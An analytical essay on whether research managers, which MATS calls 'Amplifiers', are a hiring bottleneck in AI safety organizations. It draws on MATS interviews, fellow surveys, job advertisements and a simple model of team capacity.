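# Research managers and "Amplifiers" as a bottleneck in AI safety organizations

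## What MATS meant by an "Amplifier"

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers do this work at the companies that train the most capable models (the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), at small nonprofits and in universities. Some people on their teams, often called research managers, plan projects, coach researchers and get papers finished instead of running experiments. Since 2024, some people who train and hire safety researchers have argued that teams have too few people in this role, and that the shortage may be worse than the shortage of researchers. The training program MATS named people in this role "Amplifiers".

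MATS places new safety researchers, called fellows, with experienced ones, called mentors, for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. According to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. MATS has to decide whom to admit and what to teach, and if it misjudges what employers want, its fellows finish with skills that nobody is hiring for. It had grown wary of leaving that judgement to the intuition of a few people, so its staff asked employers. MATS has an interest in the answers, because it employs research managers and its staff count themselves among the Amplifiers.

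### The 2024 interviews

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024, reports the answers from 31 interviews held over the preceding winter and spring. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and all interviewees were promised anonymity. Carson Jones and a colleague who writes under the username yams did most of the work. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, scoped and edited the project, and McKenna Fitzgerald advised.

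They published a consensus in their own words, without attributing any view to a person or organization or saying who agreed, so a reader cannot tell whether a given ranking reflects the views of three organizations or a dozen. It is also unclear how many of the interviewees were employers. The authors list funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts alongside senior researchers and heads of organizations, but Kidd described all 31 as lab leads and hiring managers in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

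MATS's analysis covered technical AI safety, meaning research on present and future AI technology itself, as distinct from governance, policy or ethics. MATS left out governance organizations because it doubted that it had gathered enough information about them.

The project began with the common claim that a lack of research leadership is the main thing holding AI safety back. yams and colleagues found this partly right. Most small organizations form around a founder's vision or pick up senior advisers early, so they have plenty of ideas. The claim held mainly for mid-sized organizations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even there, interviewees often cared more about soft skills than high-level research insight. "Amplifier" is in effect a name for the kind of person these organizations described.

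### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorted safety researchers into three archetypes. A Connector is a conceptual thinker who links theory to experiments and opens new lines of research. Connectors can usually design and run experiments, but they choose among them based on their own theoretical models. The report's examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner.

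An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who works in short cycles, running an experiment, learning from it, and running the next. Ethan Perez is the central example, and others are Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, told Kidd about a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals and no lawyers. Kidd replied that an Iterator has research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and scope them well) and forms original hypotheses, but does so within an existing line of research. He gave his own physics doctorate as an example.

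MATS defines Amplifiers as people who know enough to be useful researchers but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects. They seldom generate research ideas. They either work in field-building, which means recruiting, training and supporting other people in AI safety, or act as lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste. yams and colleagues call their impact "multiplicative", a description rather than a measurement, because Amplifiers raise the output of the people they work with.

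MATS names four Connectors and four Iterators but no Amplifier, saying only that Amplifiers staff most field-building organizations, including MATS itself. The omission may be natural, since Amplifiers are seldom lead authors, but it leaves the definition without a known example to check it against. Kidd later gave Haimes the example of Claire Short, who went through MATS as a researcher and then joined its staff as a research manager. MATS also warns against taking the types too strictly, since abilities converge with experience and many senior researchers fit none of the three neatly.

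### Which organizations wanted Amplifiers

yams and colleagues ranked needs by type of organization. Size is in full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two half-time employees count as one.

| Type of organization | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators before Amplifiers |
| Small technical organizations (under 10 FTE) | Iterators before machine learning engineers |
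| Growing technical organizations (10 to 30 FTE) | Amplifiers before Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators before Connectors |

Academics, whom the ranking omits, also wanted Iterators most, though they rated Connectors more highly than the labs and small organizations did. So Amplifiers come first in only one kind of organization, and the size band for that kind is a little wide. According to the text, the strong need appeared as organizations approached about 20 FTE, so an organization of twelve may not have that need yet.

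Very small organizations need few Amplifiers because they are usually short of money and need to spend it on researchers, and because the founders generally have the necessary people skills among them. MATS does not explain what changes near 20 employees, but the demands on a founder's time could be part of the reason. Meeting each employee for half an hour a week takes four hours with eight employees and ten hours with twenty, before any hiring, planning or reading of drafts. The founder is often also the Connector whose ideas the organization exists to pursue.

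Frontier labs put Iterators first because their safety teams have a long backlog of experiments to run. In the comments under the report, someone speaking for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, objected that the team considered manager its most important open role at the time. A co-author replied that there was no conflict, since one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, and gave a typical request from the interviews as 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The report describes its ranking with the phrase "prioritized over", which could mean either that labs want more Iterators than Amplifiers or that they consider Iterator vacancies more important to fill. A team can want five times as many Iterators as Amplifiers and still need a manager most.

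The low demand for Connectors also needs careful interpretation. Another commenter compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the staff needed to found new organizations.

MATS ran 23 more interviews in late 2025, with more people from policy and governance than before. The interviewer's impression was that the archetypes still held but the emphasis was shifting: labs still wanted Iterators, but expected AI to take over much of their work within a few years. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance, where the job might be getting a technical idea through a government department, though the interviewer acknowledged that such roles fit the archetype only broadly. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that demand still peaked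 at 10 to 30 FTE.

### How technical an Amplifier has to be

The 2024 definition is least consistent on technical skill. yams and colleagues first require "enough context, competence, and technical facility to prove useful as researchers". They later write that Amplifiers usually hold non-technical jobs and "often have non-zero technical experience". A capable researcher could hold a non-technical job, but "often" implies that some Amplifiers have no technical experience, and it is hard to see how those people would be useful as researchers. Employers seem to have been closer to the looser version. Several growing organizations that were looking for an Amplifier with research vision told yams and colleagues that they had decided to prioritize strong soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety, and to rely on their existing leaders for the vision.

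Kidd gave a fuller account in the interview with Haimes, released in February 2026, where he called Amplifiers "plural, liminal and relational". They are plural because they do several kinds of work, such as management, communication and strategy. They are liminal because they stand between operations or human resources staff and researchers. They have more technical knowledge than the operations staff and can read a research paper, but they don't work hands-on with models every day as researchers do. They are relational because their results show up as benefits to other people. Kidd says the nearest job in the technology industry is the technical program manager, who coordinates engineers and may write little code but will struggle without knowing how to.

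This fixes much of the problem with the definition. The job is now to make other people's research go better, and technical knowledge is a requirement for it. But Kidd isn't consistent about this requirement. He also tells Haimes that plenty of great Amplifiers never did a doctorate or a technical master's degree, and manage with people skills and enough technical context, or perhaps with a technical co-founder. With such a co-founder, someone with little technical knowledge could count as an Amplifier.

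### Operations staff, research leads and mentors

Kidd is firmest about the distinction between research management and operations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published material on hiring in the field, describes operations as the back end of an organization: contracts, payroll, shared documents, recruitment systems. Kidd complains to Haimes that people in the field habitually call everything other than research "operations". At MATS, he says, operations staff have mostly done operations at other companies, while research managers tend to come from academia, AI safety research or data science, with a few from product management.

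He also mentions that plenty of MATS's operations staff can read machine learning papers, and do so for fun. So reading papers cannot be the whole difference. Kidd's answer is that a technical program manager typically has more experience of research or engineering. The object of the work seems at least as good a test. Operations staff keep the organization running, and an Amplifier works on the research projects and with the people doing them. (Kidd blurs even this when he lists "people operations" among the Amplifier-shaped jobs that growing organizations need to fill.)

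A research lead sets the direction of a team's research and judges its quality, and the Amplifier is the lead's lieutenant. A mentor at MATS plays the lead's part for a fellow. MATS lists guidance from a senior researcher separately from the support of a research manager, who helps scope the project, keep it moving and remove obstacles. Cameron Holmes, who became a research manager at MATS in 2025, writes in *About my Job* that research managers sometimes advise on the research itself, but that this guidance comes mainly from mentors. When Haimes suggested that MATS was producing Amplifiers by turning its fellows into future leaders, Kidd replied that MATS mostly aims to produce research leads and that relatively few of its former fellows have taken Amplifier jobs.

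"Research manager" means different jobs in different sources. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Google separates "research managers" from "people managers", and that MATS tries to do the same with its mentors and its research managers. On that comparison, MATS's mentors correspond to Google's research managers, and MATS's research managers correspond to Google's people managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* combines the two roles when it describes a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, "e.g., as research managers". Anyone counting research manager vacancies from such sources could easily count two different jobs as one.

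### Two hard cases

Daniel Filan earned a doctorate in AI at Berkeley, decided against a research career, and became a senior research manager at MATS because he liked being around researchers and talking about their work. He was an Amplifier for the fellows, but Kidd told Haimes that Filan also ran the selection of mentors for about a year and a half. That work for the program as a whole was closer to a research lead's, because choosing mentors means judging which research deserves support.

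The label therefore describes a job better than it describes a person, and it depends on who chooses the research questions. A researcher who takes on a team and still chooses what it investigates is a research lead. If they leave that choice to someone else and spend their time on planning and managing people, they have become an Amplifier, however many papers they have written. Kidd's "relational" test does not distinguish the two roles, because a good research lead's success also shows in other people's work.

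The opposite case is a skilled manager who cannot read a machine learning paper. Kidd's description rules this person out. MATS's recruitment post, written by research managers, more or less does too, saying that being friendly and supportive is not enough without some technical background, because fellows need useful feedback. Holmes seems less strict in *About my Job*, which says that a deep technical understanding "isn't always necessary" and that a research manager can help a good deal by asking a fellow about priorities, collaborators and doubts while treating the project almost as a black box. But Holmes is not quite a counterexample, having studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. Someone with that background may lack depth in a fellow's subject but should still be able to follow a technical argument.

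The formal requirements are looser than either account suggests. The essential qualifications in MATS's *Research Manager*, a job advertisement updated in October 2026, include a degree or equivalent experience in science, engineering or the social sciences, familiarity with the basic ideas of AI risk, and two to five years in some mix of six kinds of work, including technical research, project management, people management and mentoring. Machine learning engineering is listed only as desirable. MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, for the post above, requires at least two years in a technical industry as well as three in management.

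A manager who cannot understand the research papers could therefore meet the stated requirements for the junior post. They could keep a fellow on schedule and notice when two collaborators had stopped talking, but they would have to rely on the fellow to tell them whether last week's experiment had answered its question. An organization of 25 people might still be glad to have them, but it would have hired a people manager, and other industries train those in large numbers.

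## What research managers do and how much they add

### The job at MATS

By default, a MATS fellow and mentor meet for 30 minutes a week and talk only about the research. A London research manager writes in *What I like about MATS and Research Management* that the research manager helps with "literally everything else". Some mentors give much more time. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the median fellow that winter had about two hours a week of contact with their mentor.

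The manager also meets each fellow once a week, for about half an hour by Holmes's estimate in *About my Job*. They discuss how the project and the fellow are doing, which experiments to run next, what to finish by the following week and what to ask the mentor. Follow-up takes roughly another hour per fellow, though the amount varies, and can include commenting on a draft, helping with a grant application or sorting out trouble with computing or expenses. The manager may also send the mentor a summary of the meeting, leaving out anything sensitive. Beyond the project, managers help with career plans, quarrels between collaborators and general wellbeing. One fellow told MATS that their manager's questions had made them realize they were almost constantly short of sleep.

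This arrangement dates from late 2023. Before that, MATS offered optional coaching called Scholar Support, and the coaches rarely met the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, so nobody was well placed to notice a problem both fellows had. MATS then tried having a staff member meet each of mentor Ethan Perez's fellows every week. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then wrote him a report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS made this the standard model the following winter.

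One reason to have a research manager who is not the mentor is to save the mentor's time. Another is that mentors help decide which fellows may stay on after the main program, so a fellow who is stuck has a reason to hide it from them. The fellow can tell the manager instead, and the manager can pass it on if the fellow agrees. One mentor said that without the manager's weekly meeting, they would have caught their fellow's small doubts and dissatisfactions much later or not at all.

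A commenter on the retrospective worried that if managers write the reports, fellows don't learn to "manage up", or keep their own supervisor informed. A MATS staff member agreed that the skill matters but doubted that a ten-week program had much time for it. Another staff member had asked fellows to edit the reports before Perez saw them.

Senior research managers each lead three or four other managers, and usually keep some fellows of their own. Holmes held weekly check-ins with his managers, took on their difficult cases and ran a session where the London team discussed anonymized cases. He had half as many fellows as before, and direct research management took less than half his time. He spent the rest on hiring, events, office space and, at one point, a catering system. He calls his week atypical, but the London manager quoted above thinks that shaping MATS's growth does more good than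 the coaching. If that is right, estimates of how much managers help fellows leave out a large part of their work.

### Other jobs with the same title

ERA, an existential risk research fellowship in Cambridge, England, gave its managers a broader job in 2023. They hired the fellows, helped them rewrite their proposals and found mentors for those who didn't yet have one. By ERA's estimates, the time this took varied widely between fellows.

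| Task at ERA | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Weekly meeting | 1 hour a week |
| Preparing for the meeting | 30 minutes a week |
| Feedback on drafts and code | Up to 30 minutes a week, plus 1 to 2 hours on the final output |
| Discussing ideas and careers | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Chance conversations in the office | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Messages | Up to 30 minutes a week |
| Clarifying how the project would reduce risk | 2 to 5 hours, mostly before the start |

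The weekly items add up to 1.5 hours for an undemanding ERA fellow and 4.5 hours for a demanding one. Holmes's figures for MATS come to 1.5 hours for an ordinary fellow.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Its research affiliates have no line manager, and in 2026 it advertised for a part-time research manager to be their main source of regular support. According to CLR's *Open Position*, the manager would spend two to three hours a week on each affiliate who wanted help. The manager would comment on the research, bluntly if an affiliate asked for that, but would not set its direction, manage anyone or answer for anyone's performance. CLR also promises not to ask the manager to tell its managing director anything the manager wouldn't tell the researcher. A MATS manager mostly supplements a mentor, whereas CLR's manager would have to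 do some of a supervisor's work without a supervisor's authority.

Holmes has since left MATS to become a research manager in the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. ERA notes that a manager in a permanent team has to keep researchers satisfied enough to stay and fit each project into the organization's overall agenda. ERA gave little attention to either, because its fellows left after a few months and chose their own subjects.

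The load differs even among fellowships. Managers at Pivotal, a nine-week program in London, give weekly help with scoping, obstacles and career planning, which sounds much like the role at MATS. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by a former manager at the MARS fellowship, recommends Pivotal's "Guide to Research Management" for an overview of the typical duties. But the former manager oversaw six research groups at MARS, and describes a typical contract as five groups of three or four fellows. That is 15 to 20 people, compared with about six for a manager at MATS. *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a 2026 advertisement from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, counts research management as only 0.7 of a full-time post.

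### One extra fellow per manager

MATS fellows estimate that research management lets them get 18% more done on average. Daniel Filan cites this figure in MATS's recruitment post and calculates that a manager, who has about six fellows, adds about as much as one more average fellow would (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). He calls taking the numbers at face value "plausible but not obvious".

The result is only as good as the percentage.

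| Gain per fellow | Extra fellows' worth of work, with six fellows |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 14% | 0.84 |
| 18% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.80 |

A manager with six fellows needs to raise each fellow's output by about 17% to add one fellow's worth of work. A manager at MARS with 20 fellows would need to raise it by only 5%, but would presumably help each fellow less because they have less time for each.

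Filan's calculation leaves out any help to mentors, and it treats 18% more work from six people as equivalent to a seventh person. A seventh fellow would need a mentor, and 95% of the mentors Rocket and colleagues surveyed said that time spent on one more fellow would come out of their own projects. But MATS exists largely to train researchers, and a seventh fellow would add another trained researcher, while extra output from the other six would not.

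Filan doesn't say which survey the 18% comes from. The closest published figure is from the winter 2023-24 survey, in which MATS asked fellows by what percentage research management had changed the amount they accomplished. The mean answer was 14% and the median 10%. The retrospective also contains an 18% figure, but it is for how much mentors improved at mentoring. At the mean of 14%, Filan's manager would add the output of 0.84 of a fellow.

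MATS also asked the same fellows how many extra productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks, a question that Rocket and colleagues describe as functionally similar. The mean was 21 hours and the median was 10. For someone working 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total, these are gains of about 5% and 2.5%, far below the 14% and 10% that fellows gave for accomplishments. Part of the gap could be real, since a manager who talks a fellow out of a pointless experiment improves the work without adding hours. The percentages would also be higher if measured against productive hours, since few people are productive for 40 hours a week. Still, the 5% row in the table is a reasonable reading of what MATS's fellows reported.

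### Who benefits

One former fellow commented under the recruitment post that their manager, Jeffrey Heninger, had improved their productivity and later outcomes by more than 100%. They had done a few research projects before MATS and could imagine being much more miserable, and unproductive for long stretches, without him. The estimate may well be right for that person, but the earlier projects presumably also lacked a MATS mentor, office and cohort, so we can't use them to isolate the manager's contribution.

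The comment suggests how an average like 18% could come about. If one fellow in six doubles their output and the other five gain nothing, the average gain is 17%, and the manager has still added one fellow's worth of work. In the winter survey, the mean was well above the median for both hours and accomplishments, which is consistent with a few fellows gaining a lot and most gaining a little. The median fellow called research management a "small portion" of the value they got from MATS, but rated it 8 out of 10 on whether they would recommend it. An experienced researcher working alone said they hadn't needed help staying on track, and another fellow credited their manager with resolving serious problems in their group.

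In ERA's anonymous survey of its 2023 fellows, respondents rated research management highly overall, but how much they valued it also varied a lot. ERA thinks this probably depended on how available their mentor was, how well the manager knew the subject and how much support the fellow felt they needed. Some fellows thought the managers were too junior, and most found it considerably more useful to discuss the substance of their research with mentors than with managers. ERA warns that not all fellows responded, and that those with criticisms may have been less inclined to respond.

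The point about mentors fits what MATS saw in the four-month extension that followed the winter program. Mentors were less involved, and fellows found research management more helpful than before, though some junior fellows were unsure what to use a manager for. (Only 16 of the 36 fellows answered the survey at the end, and 18 took part in the follow-up.) So research management seems to be partly a substitute for a supervisor's attention. A manager would then add more in a team whose research lead is overstretched than in one whose lead has time for everyone.

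MATS also asked whether mentors could have done the managers' work. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. The other 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have. For their fellows, the alternative to a manager was more help from the mentor, so the manager added less than if the alternative had been no help. That extra help would have taken the mentors' time. Mentors reported gaining a median of four productive hours over the ten weeks and getting 12% more done on average. Only about 15 mentors answered, judging by the totals in the retrospective.

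Later evidence is thinner. In a 2025 survey that received 123 responses, MATS asked its alumni what had made the program useful to them. Thirteen named one-to-one support from MATS staff, 32 named improved skills and 24 named professional connections. Managers may have helped with the skills too, so the counts aren't a reliable ranking, and MATS cautions that the answers are subjective.

### Why self-estimates are weak, and what would be better

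A fellow who says a manager raised their output by 18% has to estimate what they would have done in the same twelve weeks without one. Fellows may overstate the manager's effect, because they also improve during a program for other reasons and may give the manager some of the credit. They have usually come to like the manager, and they are answering a survey from the manager's employer. They may also understate the effect, because if a manager notices a conflict early and defuses it, the fellow may never learn that the manager helped.

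MATS's older surveys give some reason to doubt that the questions measure much. Fellows in summer 2023 reported gaining an average of 22 productive hours from Scholar Support, the coaching that MATS was about to replace with research management. MATS considered research management a clear improvement, but the next cohort reported gaining 21 hours from it. Scholar Support was optional, so the fellows who used it may have been those with the most to gain. If that doesn't explain the result, either research management was no better for fellows or the question couldn't detect the difference.

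Surveys can also reward the wrong behavior, because a manager who depends on good ratings has a reason not to push back on fellows' plans. Holmes writes that he has to make himself push back, since deferring to fellows too much fails them in the end. CLR plans to judge its research manager largely by how useful affiliates say the manager is.

A stronger test would compare researchers who had a manager with similar researchers who didn't. *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2020) came close to this by studying India's 42 public research laboratories, where new managers arrived at different times between 1994 and 2006. Laboratories still waiting for a new manager provide a rough comparison, provided that the timing of arrivals was unrelated to how each laboratory was already doing. New managers aligned with the national research reforms raised patenting by 58% and publications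 per scientist by 11%. These managers ran laboratories, so the results are only weak evidence about weekly coaching, but a training program could use the same method.

MATS could go further and assign research managers at random. It now takes about 120 fellows per cohort, and in summer 2026 it promised each MATS fellow a dedicated research manager, which leaves no comparison group. It could instead give half of them a weekly manager and the other half the older, optional coaching, then have graders score the results without knowing which fellows got which. MATS has already used alumni to grade fellows' research plans. It would be best to randomize by mentor, so that all of a mentor's fellows get the same support, because a mentor who gets reports on one fellow may start to treat the others differently.

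The main difficulty is getting enough fellows for an experiment. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect, where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of fellows' scores is half the average score, d is 0.6 for a 30% gain, and one cohort is enough. An 18% gain would take about 250 fellows, or two cohorts, and a 10% gain about 800, or nearly seven cohorts.

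## Does a lack of managers limit safety teams?

A bottleneck is the input that limits output now, so that adding more of it helps while adding more of the others does little. For a safety team, output could be R, the number of researchers doing properly supervised work. Let A be the number of good researchers on staff or applying, M the number of managers, s the number of researchers each manager can supervise, F the number of researchers the team can pay, and P the number its project ideas can keep busy. Then

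R = min(A, s × M, F, P)

and only the smallest of the four terms matters. Another manager adds up to s researchers if s × M is the smallest, and none if it isn't.

Managers are the bottleneck if teams have more good experiments and applicants than they can supervise, if one manager makes several hires possible, and if neither money nor ideas is a tighter limit. In that case, adding a manager would help a team more than adding a researcher.

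As an illustration, suppose four managers supervise six researchers each. All 24 places are full, and ten good applicants are waiting.

| Managers | Places | Researchers at work | Applicants still waiting | Researchers added by the last manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 10 | |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 36 | 34 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 42 | 34 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth manager would let this team add six researchers, while an eleventh good applicant would add none. If asked which role it needs more of, the team would still say researchers, because it could use ten more of them and only two more managers. Once it had six managers, it would have two unfilled places for researchers, and only another applicant would help.

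### Are good applicants waiting?

*There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by someone whose organization was hiring, estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable bar than the organization could hire. The applicants to that hiring round could probably have staffed a handful of new organizations.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution, however, that hiring managers say they have the money and the need but find it extremely hard to hire because applicants are below their bar. Conor Barnes runs the job board at the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In a February 2026 comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, he wrote that applicants often have great credentials but lack the context or the particular skills for the role. He added that a need for more people doesn't necessarily mean organizations have the management capacity to absorb them.

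John Teichman's late-2025 interviews for MATS suggest how both accounts can be true. Organizations that can't spare anyone to train juniors hire only people who need very little supervision. They also can't risk a bad hire, so they rely on having worked with the candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. It may be that many applicants could do useful work under supervision but few could do it without. If so, a new manager would both create places and let the organization hire people who need more supervision.

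Nobody has counted how many of the rejected applicants would do well with a supervisor, and counting them would be hard. Some organizations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

When MATS posted its 2024 report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that employers' needs are a limited measure of impact. The commenter argued that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably done most of the easy work, and the next Iterator will add less. The co-author yams replied that the interviewees were pursuing varied lines of research, each of which could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if not for a shortage of management and, to a lesser extent, money. The co-author also suggested raising the commenter's figure of 100 by a few orders of magnitude.

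Taken literally, that means at least 10,000 people, which is hard to believe. But the objection was also weak, at least in 2024. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that its team's whole branch of interpretability research had perhaps 50 full-time positions that April.

The co-author, yams, accepted that more of the same kind of talent brings diminishing returns, and claimed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would get more out of interpretability than 30 Iterators. That would require the seven to be, on average, more than four times as productive per person as the 30. yams offered no evidence for this, and the claim seems better read as an argument for mixed teams than as an estimate.

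### How many hires a manager makes possible

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interpretability team. The researcher who objected to MATS's ranking quoted the team's April 2024 hiring notes in a comment under the report by yams and colleagues: "Our growth is likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity". According to Anthropic, the team then had 17 people, had hired ten in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025.

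Anthropic's job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* explains why the team paired technical leads with managers. Each of its three subteams needed leadership in research, engineering, project management and people management, and the team thought this was too much for one person once a subteam grew. By default, the manager would handle people and projects, including hiring, and the technical lead would be mainly responsible for research direction.

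Later the team seems to have had enough managers. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* states that the team has no open manager posts but is actively hiring engineers and scientists. The bottleneck had moved to those roles, as it does in the example after the sixth manager. The team's requirements had also risen. In 2024 it asked for two years of management experience and treated technical experience as a bonus, but it later asked for a background in machine learning or a related field. yams had predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements if management became a severe bottleneck. However, Anthropic doesn't say how it found its managers, and it can easily set strict requirements for a job that isn't open.

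yams also tried to put a value on the manager who makes room for five to ten Iterators. If that manager is responsible for about half of their output, the manager is "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. This holds only if the team couldn't otherwise have hired those people and can get them once the manager arrives.

Under those conditions, the estimate is arguably too low. Without the manager, none of the five to ten people would be there, so the gain from hiring the manager is all of their work. Halving that gain splits the credit between the manager and the people managed, which may be fair but doesn't help a team choose its next hire. If the team could have taken on the same people without the manager, the manager is worth only the improvement in their work, which Filan put at about one extra fellow. A manager could therefore be worth anywhere from one researcher to ten, depending on how firm the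 limit on places is.

A lack of managers doesn't seem to limit the frontier labs much. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He also said that team was tripling in size every year. The labs have evidently kept growing by giving each manager more people, though perhaps this has reduced quality somewhat.

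The example gives a rough idea of when this stops being worthwhile. If each of the four managers takes a seventh researcher, the team has 28, and its total output rises unless each person's output falls by more than 14%. MATS fellows estimate that a manager lets them get 18% more done, which implies that they would get about 15% less done without one. For total output to fall, sharing a manager with one more person would therefore have to do almost as much harm as losing the manager. On these figures, a shortage of research managers probably doesn't stop a team from adding a seventh researcher per manager. MATS fellows also have mentors, whose time may limit the team's size more.

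A team can also promote one of its own researchers, as yams pointed out. In the example, this leaves 23 researchers and 30 places, so the team can hire seven of its ten applicants. It ends up with 30 researchers, as it would if it had hired the fifth manager from outside, but with a new researcher in place of an experienced one. That may be a small loss while good applicants are waiting, provided that someone on the staff is able and willing to manage.

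More managers would not help some organizations grow. MATS found that some larger, well-established organizations clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't, because internal rules limited the size of each team.

### Money and ideas

Hiring a fifth manager and six new researchers means paying seven more salaries. Kidd thinks the money is available, and *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years.

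However, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of this capital is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. It is a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. An organization waiting for a grantmaker to read its application is short of money, however much philanthropists hope to spend eventually. The smallest organizations are usually short of money too, so the premise about money fits frontier labs and well-funded mid-sized organizations best.

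Research ideas were plentiful in 2024. The labs had a backlog of experiments, and funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they wanted more proposals on a few existing lines of research and fewer speculative new ones. By late 2025, MATS was less sure of this, and thought that people who set new research agendas might be more valuable to the field than extra staff for existing ones.

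Employers' answers may be a poor guide here, as the commenter who brought up chief executives argued. In another comment, yams defended job openings and grantmakers' preferences as "a decent proxy" for what the field lacks. That is reasonable for existing organizations, but new organizations also create jobs. Two founders who could each supervise five people would employ all ten applicants in the example without an extra research manager. *There should be more AI safety orgs* made the same argument from its surplus of candidates, calling for more organizations. Founders who can supervise that many people are probably rarer than managers, but since they could also employ these applicants, unplaced applicants alone are not evidence of a shortage of managers.

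### Can a research manager stand in for a research lead?

Drawing on Teichman's interviews, MATS reports that technical organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise and mentor, because each can take only so many juniors before quality suffers. This differs slightly from the shortage MATS described in 2024. The growing demand for Amplifiers is a separate, less prominent finding. The write-up synthesizes impressions from interviews, and Teichman said in the comments that MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

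Whether a research manager can relieve this shortage depends on how much of a senior researcher's supervision is about research. Suppose a research lead has 12 hours a week for supervision and each researcher needs two. The lead can supervise six people. If a manager takes over part of those two hours, the lead can supervise more.

| Share of supervision the manager takes over | Researchers per lead |
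|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 10% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 12 |

The table leaves out the time the lead and the manager spend talking. It is also based on the assumption that a manager can do the delegated work as well as the lead would. Once the manager has taken over everything that isn't research judgement, a second manager adds nothing and the team needs another lead.

Anthropic gave the manager two of the four kinds of leadership it listed, which implies that managers can take on a large share of the work of leading a team. Mentors at MATS reported gaining only a few hours over a whole program, which implies a smaller share. Both could be right, because a line manager in a company also handles pay, performance and hiring, which mostly don't concern a fellowship mentor.

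A research manager can't supply research taste, which MATS describes as perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to cultivate. If a junior researcher keeps choosing poor experiments, a manager may help by noticing that the project is going nowhere and getting the lead to look at it, but the lead still has to work out what is wrong. A research manager is therefore most useful to a lead who is busy with work other than research, and much less useful to a team that has no lead with good research judgement.

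### What automation would change

Most of the technical organizations in the late-2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Organizations also told MATS that they expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years.

Kidd made a different forecast in January 2026, telling The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably become the most sought-after type within a year or two. His reason was that AI was reducing the technical skill people need to contribute, which left management and people skills as the limit. He said this rested on his own predictions about AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published the same month, also predicts a growing need for experienced managers who can oversee AI output and coordinate teams of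 people and AI systems.

These forecasts disagree partly because "managing" an AI agent may have little in common with managing a person. Teichman heard that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. Catching bad design takes technical judgement, but an agent doesn't need career advice or help getting along with collaborators. If agents did the work of the six researchers in the example, the fifth manager would no longer make six hires possible, and the team would mainly need someone who could tell which results to trust. Automation seems to favor research leads and senior engineers over Amplifiers in this kind of work. Kidd's forecast is more convincing for work that consists of coordinating and persuading people, such as governance.

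### Are generalists scarcer still?

Some people who recruit for the field think the scarcest staff are generalists, who run operations, programs, hiring rounds and whole organizations. 80,000 Hours has the most evidence for this. For its *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague heard from 38 leaders of organizations working to make advanced AI go well. The later career guide cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which the hardest jobs to fill were chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior program or people manager. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested.

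The guide describes the survey result in one passage as the posts that organizations most struggled to fill, and in another as the most important bottleneck to growth. These claims differ because a post can be hard to fill without holding back an organization's work. An organization can search for a chief operating officer for a year while its founder gets by in the role and the research continues almost as before. A research manager post can also be filled in a month and still have been a bottleneck, if the organization couldn't hire anyone else until then.

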